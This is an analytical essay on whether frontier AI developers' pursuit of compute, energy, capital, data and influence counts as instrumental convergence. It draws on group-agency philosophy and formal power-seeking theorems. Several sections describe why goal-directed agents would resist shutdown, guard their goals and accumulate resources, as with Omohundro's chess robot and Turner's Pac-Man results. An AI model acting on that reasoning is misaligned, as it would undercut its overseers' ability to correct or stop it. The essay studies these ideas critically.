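# Frontier AI developers' resource acquisition read as instrumental convergence

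## What does it mean to call a company's purchases instrumentally convergent?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because those means are useful for all of those goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the claim between 2008 and 2012 in the study of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers could use it to reason about how a very capable machine would behave even if they knew little about its purpose. Some people now make a similar claim about the companies that build the most capable AI. Since 2023 those companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have sought computing power, energy, capital, data, researchers and political influence on a very large scale, though their stated aims are rather different.

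A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligent AI, gives the example of drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel eventually. The destination is the final goal and the fuel is instrumental. Someone who doesn't know a driver's destination can therefore still predict that the driver will probably buy fuel. But the purchase alone doesn't show that the fuel is instrumental, because a person who wanted fuel for its own sake would buy it too.

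### The claim about machines

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system pursuing a goal would have certain tendencies, called drives, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. It would try to understand and improve its own workings. It would work out exactly what its goals are and express them as a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. Its behaviour would come to resemble that of the rational agent in economics. It would protect its utility function from alteration and itself from harm. It would also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

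Omohundro's example was a robot that cares only about winning at chess. The robot can't win games with its power cut, so it has a reason to stop anyone from cutting the power. More resources would help it too. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, lists these in general terms as space, time, free energy and matter. A later restatement of the argument, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), includes computation alongside physical resources as something most goals require. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a system that doesn't show one does not contradict the theory if someone acted to prevent it.

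Most later writers quote the thesis as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that securing them "would increase the chances" of an agent reaching its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. From this he inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the two claims this inference joins, that certain things would help agents and that agents would in fact pursue them. Bostrom discussed five convergent values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The usual list has four because it combines better reasoning and better technology as self-improvement.

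Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies because it prevents trouble that would interfere with almost any other goal. An AI company's purchases can likewise be instrumentally convergent without anyone at the company being greedy or loving power. The finance officer who signs an electricity contract may feel no more passion about it than a taxpayer feels about filing a return.

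Two of Bostrom's qualifications also matter more for companies than for the machines he had in mind. His most striking examples concern an agent with no serious rivals and with technology so advanced that it can get extra resources with almost no effort. Even if that agent wanted only to make 32 paperclips, it might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. But an agent that must give up a lot to get resources may reasonably decide that it has enough. Bostrom also wrote that when several agents of similar power compete, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands. AI companies have rivals and pay for nearly everything they get, so the thesis alone gives a reason for them to want more resources but little idea of how much more.

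### The same claim about companies

On the convergence reading, AI companies that profess different goals seek the same six resources because these serve almost any goal: compute (computing capacity), energy, capital, data, researchers and political influence. Capital can buy most of the others. Energy runs the computers, researchers turn compute and data into better models, and political influence helps a company get permits and contracts and fend off rules it dislikes. A company could use all six whether it hoped to cure diseases or make its founders rich.

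Political influence resembles neither matter nor energy, but it counts as a resource under a broader definition. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), a mathematical treatment of Omohundro's argument, treats resources as determining which actions an agent can take. This definition is deliberately not restricted to physical things, so it covers a good lobbying office as well as a power station.

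An interviewee in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has already extended instrumental convergence from machines to companies, calling it a very clear argument and saying that some of its effects are already visible in human systems and corporations. The interviewee made the comment in passing, gave no example, and did not address whether a company has goals in the sense the thesis requires or is only a place where many people pursue their own.

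### Why compute matters so much

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, until the model predicts its training data well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute is the capacity to do that arithmetic. People often measure it in gigawatts because large installations draw so much electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most demanding training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

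Developers keep paying for this growth because model performance has improved predictably with compute. Researchers track a model's prediction errors with a quantity called loss, where lower is better. As *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains, when developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more data, loss follows something close to a power law:

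L ≈ a · C<sup>−κ</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, a is a constant and κ is a small positive number called the scaling exponent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that κ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and a further cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much again. So returns diminish steeply, but no point on the curve marks a natural place to stop, and a developer can estimate the next improvement before spending the money. That is a rare thing to be able to show an investor. (Loss measures prediction, and a model's usefulness to customers tracks it only loosely, so the forecast is less complete than the formula makes it look.)

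Progress at the frontier comes mostly from compute, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry or kept private by one developer contributed only modestly to frontier gains. The compute needed to reach a modest level of ability, however, fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so a company content to trail well behind the leaders could manage with a small fraction of what they use. The demand for huge amounts of compute comes with the ambition to be at the frontier, and it is much less clear that it comes with using AI as such.

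Serving users also takes compute. A model does new computation for every answer, so a popular product needs a lot of hardware even if its developer never trains another model. Developers can also get better answers from a trained model by using more compute when it responds, and these gains may follow similar regularities. A frontier developer therefore has at least two ordinary engineering reasons to want more compute, apart from its final goals.

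### Ngo's "structurally power-seeking"

The nearest explicit precedent for the convergence reading is Richard Ngo's July 2024 blog post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. He called a group structurally power-seeking if it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power", a definition that does not depend on the group's motives. He said explicitly that the label does not imply that the people involved are selfish or their strategies mistaken, and he thought that nobody gets anything done without some structural power-seeking.

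His main subject was the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who try to prevent AI from causing disasters. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and corporations, recruiting students, and keeping research or models from public release. These cover three of the six resources (capital, influence and people) but not compute, energy or data. That is unsurprising, since the community mostly doesn't build frontier models.

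Ngo's explanation of the pattern comes close to instrumental convergence. He wrote that people who judge actions by their consequences will see power as an obvious way to get the consequences they want. He added that seeking power can repel people who think in terms of duties or virtues. This limits any convergence argument, because an agent can recognise a useful means and still decline to use it.

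He also argued that an outside observer will find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when good motives and self-interested ones so often lead to the same outcomes. For example, a charity raising money for a hospital and a swindler raising it for a yacht might both hold fundraising dinners. Judging motives is especially difficult with AI companies, because much of what outsiders know about their final goals comes from their published missions. The more strongly different goals converge on the same purchases, as the convergence reading claims they do, the less anyone can learn about a company's goals from what it buys.

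Ngo wrote very little about companies. He remarked that most big companies, "especially AGI companies", are strongly structurally power-seeking too, and that this helps to explain why society is so wary of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) He didn't elaborate, partly because he thought people already took this for granted. The post gives a definition and an insider's opinion, but no figures on what any company had acquired. All large companies accumulate money and influence, so the remark is a distinctive claim about AI only if, as "especially" implies, frontier developers do so more than other firms of their size.

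A later post, *What just happened?*, is blunter. It calls the strategies of Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, and "to a lesser extent" Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, "enormously power-seeking". Like Ngo's, the post is mainly about safety researchers, in this case how their work helped the leading companies to advance. Its judgement concerns the strategies of two particular people, so it would be a stretch to count it as evidence that any company with any goal would have behaved the same way.

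### Description, explanation, prediction

People who call the companies' purchases convergent may be making a weak claim or a stronger one. The weakest is a description, that the developers acquire the same things. Company filings, contracts and hiring records can largely settle whether that is true, although some developers disclose far more than others. Taken loosely, though, the description fits nearly every business, since a bakery also needs energy, capital and staff. It is informative about frontier developers only if the scale or mix of what they acquire is unusual, or if their goals differ enough to make the similarity surprising.

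A stronger version of the claim is that developers acquire these things because they would serve any goal. But companies may also buy the same things because they make the same product. Two bakers both buy flour because it goes into what they make, though flour is useless to most people with other plans. Fuel, in contrast, serves drivers with almost any destination. Money is clearly more like fuel. Compute is harder to place, because frontier developers need it for the specific thing they make, but many people with other purposes would also be glad to have it.

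Perhaps companies with different final goals each concluded that building frontier AI was the best way to reach them, and bought compute because building it required compute. In that case, the technology is the convergent means, and the purchases are inputs to it. Other explanations compete both with this account and with the claim that the purchases themselves are convergent. Companies may buy compute because their rivals are buying it and they fear a shortage. They may also want status, which Bostrom listed among the social reasons that largely explain why people accumulate far more than they need.

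The strongest version of the claim is a prediction that developers would keep acquiring the same things if their goals changed. A driver whose destination changes still needs fuel, whereas a baker who becomes a locksmith stops buying flour. A change of goals could therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the existing purchases equally well. The test would be imperfect, because a developer with a ten-year power contract will keep taking the power for a while whatever its new goals are, and competition could make it just as hard for a company to change what it buys.

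The prediction is also less specific than it sounds. Bostrom warned that even when convergence lets us predict which means an agent will pursue, its specific actions may be hard to predict, so the thesis can't be used to predict whether a developer will buy chips, rent them or design its own. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that the thesis can always predict even the means, because we can't always say which of two options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether ten billion dollars in cash gives a company more power than ten billion dollars' worth of chips depends on what the company plans to do next.

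## Can an AI company be treated as an agent with a goal?

Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents, so it applies to OpenAI or Google only if each company is an agent with a goal, or at least behaves enough like one. Many groups of people don't. The pedestrians on a street, for example, have no shared final goal that would explain where they are heading.

Christian List and Philip Pettit made the best-known case that some organisations are agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. A group agent is an organisation whose decisions we can explain by its own beliefs and goals, not only by those of its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List later set out three conditions for being an agent of any kind, none of which requires consciousness. An agent must have beliefs, which are states that represent how things are; goals, which are states that represent how it would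 like things to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. A company plausibly meets all three. Sales forecasts and engineering reports serve as beliefs, budgets and targets serve as goals, and the company acts when an employee signs a contract on its behalf.

According to List, a group can be an agent despite deep disagreements and power struggles among its members, provided that we still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. When workers strike together, for example, List counts the individual workers as the agents.

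### A decision that every voter opposes

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, uses a small vote to show why we can't always treat a company as believing whatever most of its decision-makers believe. If we could, we wouldn't need to speak of the company's own beliefs. Three employees own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

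| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee doubts a different premise, so each votes against the sacrifice. But each premise has the support of two of the three employees. If the group votes directly on the conclusion, it unanimously rejects the sacrifice despite accepting, by majority, every premise that would justify it. If it votes on the premises and adopts the conclusion that follows, it makes a sacrifice that none of its members supports. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

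Three colleagues could ignore the inconsistency, but this is harder for an organisation that makes a long series of decisions because, as Pettit points out, its earlier votes will eventually settle a new question in advance. Suppose the board of an AI company agrees in January that demand will outgrow its computers, in March that the company will lose its lead if it can't meet that demand, and in May that only one supplier can deliver in time. Different directors may have made up the majority each time. By June these votes commit the board to a contract with that supplier, though possibly none of the directors would have chosen it.

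List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble goes beyond simple majority voting. Their theorem, as Moen (2021) restates it in *Eliminating Group Agency*, shows that no voting rule can meet all of four conditions when the propositions are logically linked. The rule must accept any combination of consistent individual views, produce a complete and consistent set of group views, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition only by members' views on it, in the same way for every proposition. Requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes on each of k propositions guarantees consistency. But the employees' four questions would then each need more than three quarters of the votes, and the group would have no view on any of the three premises.

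List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition, as the employees do if they vote on the premises and accept what follows. They reject giving members unequal weights, partly because this is undemocratic and partly because the group would lose information spread among its members. In a company, though, a chief executive can overrule a committee, and a founder may hold most of the shareholders' votes. Where one person decides everything, the company's judgements are consistent because that person's are, and the voting example gives no reason to think the company has a mind of its own. The example therefore supports group agency better for a developer run by a divided board than for one run by its founder.

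### Is "the company wants" only shorthand?

The main objection to group agency is that "the company wants more compute" is only shorthand for facts about individuals. Researchers want bigger experiments, executives want to hit their targets, investors want growth, and each would lose something by not pushing for more compute.

Moen presses this objection by questioning whether people vote sincerely. Employee A thinks the safety measure wouldn't work. If A knows that the group will vote on the premises, A can pretend to think the danger is minor. B really thinks so, so together they form a majority, and the group rejects the sacrifice, as A hoped. Anyone who treated the group as an agent would conclude that it believes the danger is minor, although two of its three members think the opposite. To understand what happened, one has to look at A.

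*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also offers some evidence from real votes. It examines cases in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma, which can be studied because the judges publish their reasons as well as their votes. The paper argues that if the Court had a mind of its own, later courts should take a stated premise that only a minority of the judges accepted as seriously as a rationale that a majority accepted. Legal scholars instead report that such cases produce confusing precedents. The paper concludes that the dilemma reveals no gap between the attitudes of the group and those of its members. This result counts against inferring a separate mind from a voting paradox alone, although a court is an imperfect model for a company, since judges vote as equals and don't have to carry out a five-year building programme together.

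List argues that if we can't make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it really is one. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. Moen denies that we need to treat organisations this way, and economists themselves often look inside the firm, for instance at managers' private interest in growth.

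The convergence reading needs only a weaker claim than the one List defends. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes his method, which is to decide to treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its position and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict this way is an intentional system. A volcano isn't one, because physics predicts it better. List, a realist about agency, takes successful prediction as good evidence that something is an agent but doesn't think that being predictable makes it one. Dennett illustrates the two views in *True Believers*. On the realist view, asking whether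 someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus, and on the interpretive view it is like asking whether they have style.

Someone who only wants forecasts can leave that dispute open. Even if "the company wants compute" is shorthand for a long story about careers and share prices, it is useful as long as it gives the right answer. But it has to predict better than simpler methods. Extending last year's spending in a straight line would also have predicted that the developers would buy more compute, without crediting them with any beliefs or goals. The intentional stance has an advantage when circumstances change. If the usual chips ran short, the straight line would give no guidance, but an observer who took a company to be pursuing better models would expect it to try other chips, other suppliers and more economical training. The shorthand works worst when the people behind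 it disagree with one another, because it is then more useful to know what each of them wants and who can outvote whom.

### Corporations as "slow AI"

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Kuipers argues that corporations already meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, something that perceives its environment and acts on it. Kuipers thought that competition among corporations naturally leads to a survival drive, because those that fail to protect and accumulate wealth disappear. A robot might or might not have such a drive, depending on its designers.

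The best-known version of the idea that companies behave like AIs comes from a 2017 talk by the science fiction writer Charles Stross, *Dude, You Broke the Future!* He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and said they arrived between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began letting people register a company for a fee. Companies have different overt goals, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. But Stross argued that they all share a hidden goal of generating revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. They usually pursue revenue through their overt goal, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that they receive money whether or not they achieve it.

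Stross's argument comes very close to the convergence reading, in which many different aims require one common means. He was right that a company needs money to carry on, whatever it makes. But he also said that companies maximise revenue, which doesn't follow. He compared revenue to breathing, and mammals need to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as they can. "Revenue" is also too narrow a word for what frontier developers need. Some have spent more than they earned for years while investors covered the difference, so they depended on funding, whether from customers or from anyone else.

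Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made a similar comparison that year for a different purpose. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to consider whether its current course is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. He conceded that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and that the people in charge are presumably capable of insight, but he complained that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He went on to argue that the technologists who feared AI had imagined it as having their own companies' faults.

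Chiang's point about incentives is sound. Thoughtful people can run a company that does things none of them would do alone, which is a good reason not to predict a company's behaviour from the character of its staff. His diagnosis is weaker, because where a fear comes from doesn't settle whether it is justified. He also wrote that a superintelligence might just as well be a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans. The instrumental convergence argument applies directly to this case, because the mathematician would have a use for more computers.

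The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted much of the comparison in his January 2018 reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers and will be alike in some ways. He observed that Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. However, he rejected the conclusion that this likeness makes fears about AI absurd. He compared it to concluding that fusion power plants will never exist because they would resemble stars. He added that the worry began with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

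Some of Alexander's readers complained that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. That is partly fair, but Chiang also suggested that fears of AI reflect technologists' own failings and not a real threat, so Alexander was answering a claim Chiang had made. Alexander's warning that people who look for resemblances will always find a plausible-sounding argument still holds, and it applies to the convergence reading too. A company may look like a resource-hungry machine but acquire resources for different reasons, and only evidence about what companies do, and when they stop acquiring resources, can show whether the resemblance is real.

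### Where does a frontier developer begin and end?

The people and organisations around a frontier developer can want different things. A founder may want to reach AGI first, while some of the staff would rather slow down and make the models safer. Investors want a return, and a cloud partner wants the developer to keep renting its computers. A parent company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, may want better models mainly for the products it already sells. Whether a disagreement among them counts as a conflict within one agent or between several depends on where one draws the agent's boundary.

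The choice of agent also changes what counts as acquiring a resource. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 billion dollars in a developer in exchange for shares, and the developer agrees to spend all of it on the cloud company's computers. The deal counts differently for each of four candidate agents.

| Candidate agent | Its resources | Its goal | What the deal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Personal wealth, shares and votes, and control of the company while in office | Whatever that person wants | Gives the executive a larger company to run and dilutes any stake in it |
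| The company with its investors and suppliers | The partners' combined money, chips and data centres | No single goal, though all may gain if the developer grows | Moves money and computing time around inside the boundary |
| The company with its models | The company's assets and the work its models do | The company's goal, plus any tendencies that training gave the models | Adds hardware that part of the agent runs on |
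| The company | Its cash, chips, data, contracts and staff | Its mission, profit or some compromise between them | Gives it more compute, paid for in shares |

The chief executive is philosophically the easiest case. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the agency of individual humans as beyond controversy and that of collectives as well established but less axiomatic. Yet a chief executive's interests can conflict with the company's growth. A founder who wanted to build AGI might gladly sell shares to buy chips, but one who cared most about personal control would hesitate. Companies also outlast their leaders. Kuipers took Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that the two were different agents, since Apple couldn't otherwise have fired him. OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023 is harder to interpret, because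 he was reinstated within days. Kuipers allowed that a tiny company is hardly distinct from its creators, but thought that checks and balances stop even a founder from changing a large company's priorities very much. That is less convincing at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of the shareholders' votes, so for most purposes predicting what Meta will do may amount to predicting what he will do.

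By List's standards, a frontier developer and its investors and suppliers are cooperating agents rather than a single agent, like villagers who jointly provide a public good. The developer could hardly train its models without these partners, but they have no common procedure for forming beliefs or making decisions, and some of them back several developers at once or build competing models. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sold it computing capacity while developing its own models. Widening the boundary to include the partners is still useful for accounting. In the 10-billion-dollar deal, an observer who looks only at the developer may record 10 billion in new capital and another 10 billion in new compute, although the partners together have gained only whatever new machines the cloud company then buys.

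The case for including the models is stronger than it was a few years ago, because they now write much of the developers' code. List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware, and expects the boundaries between kinds of hardware to blur. However, as long as the models do what the staff ask, including them adds to the company's abilities without changing its goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the more extreme case of corporations made up of AI systems, and argues that selection would turn these corporations into coherent agents. Lower-level AI workers might not share their managers' goals, but they would have less power over what the corporation did. The paper allows, though, that the corporation's goals might come to match those of a large, unified group of lower-level agents whose labour the managers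 valued.

People still run the frontier developers, but many copies of one model doing valuable engineering work would form a large and fairly unified group. If training had given that model even a slight preference for approaches that use more compute, the preference could show up in its code and advice. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell the model's tendency from the company's strategy. This possibility is a reason to watch for such effects, but it doesn't yet show that the models have goals of their own or that such goals affect what the company buys.

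The company itself remains the most workable choice of agent. It owns the chips, employs the researchers and is responsible for the contracts, and its board and managers can turn many people's views into one decision. Its boundaries are still unclear. Kuipers noted that most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its people, so a researcher is both part of the agent and a resource that a rival can hire away. At Google and Meta, the company that makes the large purchases also runs enormous businesses in search, advertising or social media. Treating only the AI division as the agent is difficult because it mostly receives a budget from its parent, but treating the whole parent as the agent includes some data centres that would exist without any frontier models. A fair comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic has to use the parent, because the parent makes or approves the decision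 to spend, and then estimate how much of the spending is for AI.

A company's goal is harder to identify than its assets. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, US for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The directors have considerable freedom in weighing these aims, and an observer can learn something about the balance only when the aims conflict, for instance if a company turns down a profitable contract that its mission seems to rule out. Not knowing the balance hardly weakens a forecast that the company will keep buying compute, but it greatly weakens a forecast of what would happen if the goal changed, because that requires knowing the original goal.

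## When do different goals lead to the same means?

An observer who can't tell how a company weighs profit against its mission may still be able to predict some of its behaviour if most of the goals it might have call for the same means. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when this happens. Most of them asked whether very capable machines would try to take power from humanity, but their arguments are about goals and options in general, so they apply to any company that meets their assumptions.

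### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those things. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one at the expense of the others.

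Goal Pursuit can also fail for reasons unrelated to morality. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would be useful, but Gallow is unlikely to try, because trying would take time that Gallow values more and might well fail.

Both points apply to companies. A power station of its own would help almost any AI company, but that doesn't mean almost all of them will build one. Construction would take managers' attention from other work, the station might open years late, and it might burn gas that the company had promised not to burn. Goal Realization is hardly in dispute for AI companies, since they could all use more compute and money. The convergence reading depends on Goal Pursuit, which is much harder to establish.

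Even Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how far an agent will go in pursuing something. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he notes that few people seek money at great expense to others and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Arguments that AI could end human control therefore need a third claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents would pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Interpreting companies' resource acquisition as instrumental convergence doesn't require such an extreme claim, but it does have to explain their enormous purchases.

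### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a result about when different goals lead to the same means. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states the agent can be in. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R represents the agent's final goal by giving every state a number for how good it is, by the agent's standards, to spend one time step there.

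The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but it counts later rewards for less. It multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. Two companies with different discount rates can therefore want the same thing equally but disagree about whether it is worth waiting for. Suppose a step is a year and a new data centre will bring a reward of 10 in three years. A company with a γ of 0.9 values that reward at 7.29 today, while a company with a γ of 0.5 values it at only 1.25.

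V*(s) stands for the most discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and makes the best possible choices from then on. This number measures how good a position is for one particular goal. To measure how much power a position gives, Turner and colleagues averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the present state, which the agent can no longer change. This leaves a sum of future rewards with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Those weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the sum into a weighted average. POWER is therefore how good a future the agent could secure from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have.

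Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. If the agent can choose between two such states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With three states, it is 3/4. In this model, each additional option increases POWER by less than the one before, and going from nine options to ten adds less than 0.01, so a company that already has many ways forward gains little by adding another.

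POWER depends on which goals go into the average, and nobody knows how likely each goal is. To avoid this problem, Turner and colleagues took any reward function and shuffled its values among the states in every possible way. They say that "most" reward functions favour an option if, whichever function one starts from, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour that option as favour the alternative.

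Their theorem compares two actions, A and B, that lead into separate parts of the environment. It applies when the futures open to the agent after A include a copy of all those open after B, meaning that renaming the states would turn B's futures into some of A's. In that case, A is optimal at least as often as B for most reward functions. If a reward function makes B strictly better, swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts after A makes A strictly better. So among the versions of a reward function made by shuffling its rewards between states, each one that favours B is paired with one that favours A. Any extra futures after A can only increase the number of versions that favour A.

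A company might have to choose between a grant restricted to drug research and an equally large grant that it can spend on anything. The open grant allows everything the drug grant does and more, so it is the better choice for most goals. Even a company that only wants to design drugs loses nothing by taking it.

The same reasoning explains why agents in these models tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues modelled shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, and proved that an agent maximising only its long-run average reward will avoid ending up there for most reward functions. In their Pac-Man example, the game's rules stay the same but the rewards are shuffled among outcomes, and most versions still give the player a reason not to die immediately. For one small environment, they showed that at least half of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable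 Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised that to at least three quarters.

Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Their result applies to a purchase of compute only if buying leaves the company with more possible futures than not buying, and a purchase that commits the company for years may leave it with fewer. They also warned that their results cover only agents that choose perfectly and can see their whole situation. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to behaviour that real systems learn, which is closer to a company's position, since no company chooses perfectly.

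The definition of POWER also doesn't guarantee that agents will seek it. Turner and colleagues described an environment in which moving north leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving north-east is still better for two thirds of the reward functions, because the more powerful position is a detour for those goals. Similarly, a company that already knows it wants to build a medical transcription service may do best to build it directly, without first acquiring general-purpose resources.

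### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resources directly. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent acts in each. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some require the agent to have particular resources. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It may be indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its utility.

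A plan for one region is a "cheap lunch" if it gives back every resource that goes into it and yields something extra along the way. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources at the start. Three theorems follow, none of them mathematically hard by the paper's own account.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch in it, and its best plan for everywhere else leaves enough spare resources to start taking the lunch. Taking it then does no harm, so at least one of the agent's best plans includes taking resources from that region. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans include taking some. The last theorem drops the assumption of indifference. The agent still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere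 is greater than the most that the state of the region can matter to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a toy world made of bits. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it permanently, to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s to turn into 1s in the others, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it still turns the 0s there into 1s or burns them, because an unused 0 adds nothing to its goal.

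A data centre that earns back its cost is a cheap lunch in roughly this sense, and the town where it stands is one of the regions. A company that cared only slightly about the town's water supply or electricity bills would still build there if the rest of its business gained enough. But it would need a permit to use the town's water and would have to pay for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected agents to trade for as long as trade brought them more than taking by force would, and trade is nearly always better for a company that faces courts, governments and rivals. Having to pay for resources makes them much less like cheap lunches.

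Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these theorems largely unsurprising, since an agent may destroy things it cares little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. How an agent treats a region depends on how much weight it gives that region, and the theorems give no reason to expect a low weight. If designers gave a high weight to the region where humans live, the agent would move resources into it. For a company, part of this weight comes from outside, because a fine for draining a town's reservoir gives even an indifferent company a reason not to drain it.

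### What a price does

A small example shows how much the price matters. A company has to decide whether to buy a large block of computing capacity. If it buys, it can later become a seller of AI assistants, a designer of drugs or a scientific institute, whichever it likes best. If it doesn't buy, it will be a consultancy that helps other firms use existing models. The values 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 different orders, each standing for a different goal, and the consultancy gets each value in six of them. The price is in the same units as the values.

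| Value of the consultancy | Best outcome after buying | Gain from buying, before the price | Buy if free? | Buy at 1.5? | Buy at 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | No | No | No |
| **Share of goals that favour buying** | | | **75%** | **50%** | **25%** |

When the capacity is free, only a company that likes the consultancy best turns it down. At a price of 1.5, half of the goals favour buying it. At 2.5 a quarter do, and above 3 none do. The capacity opens up the same three futures at every price, so whether different goals converge on buying it depends on what it costs.

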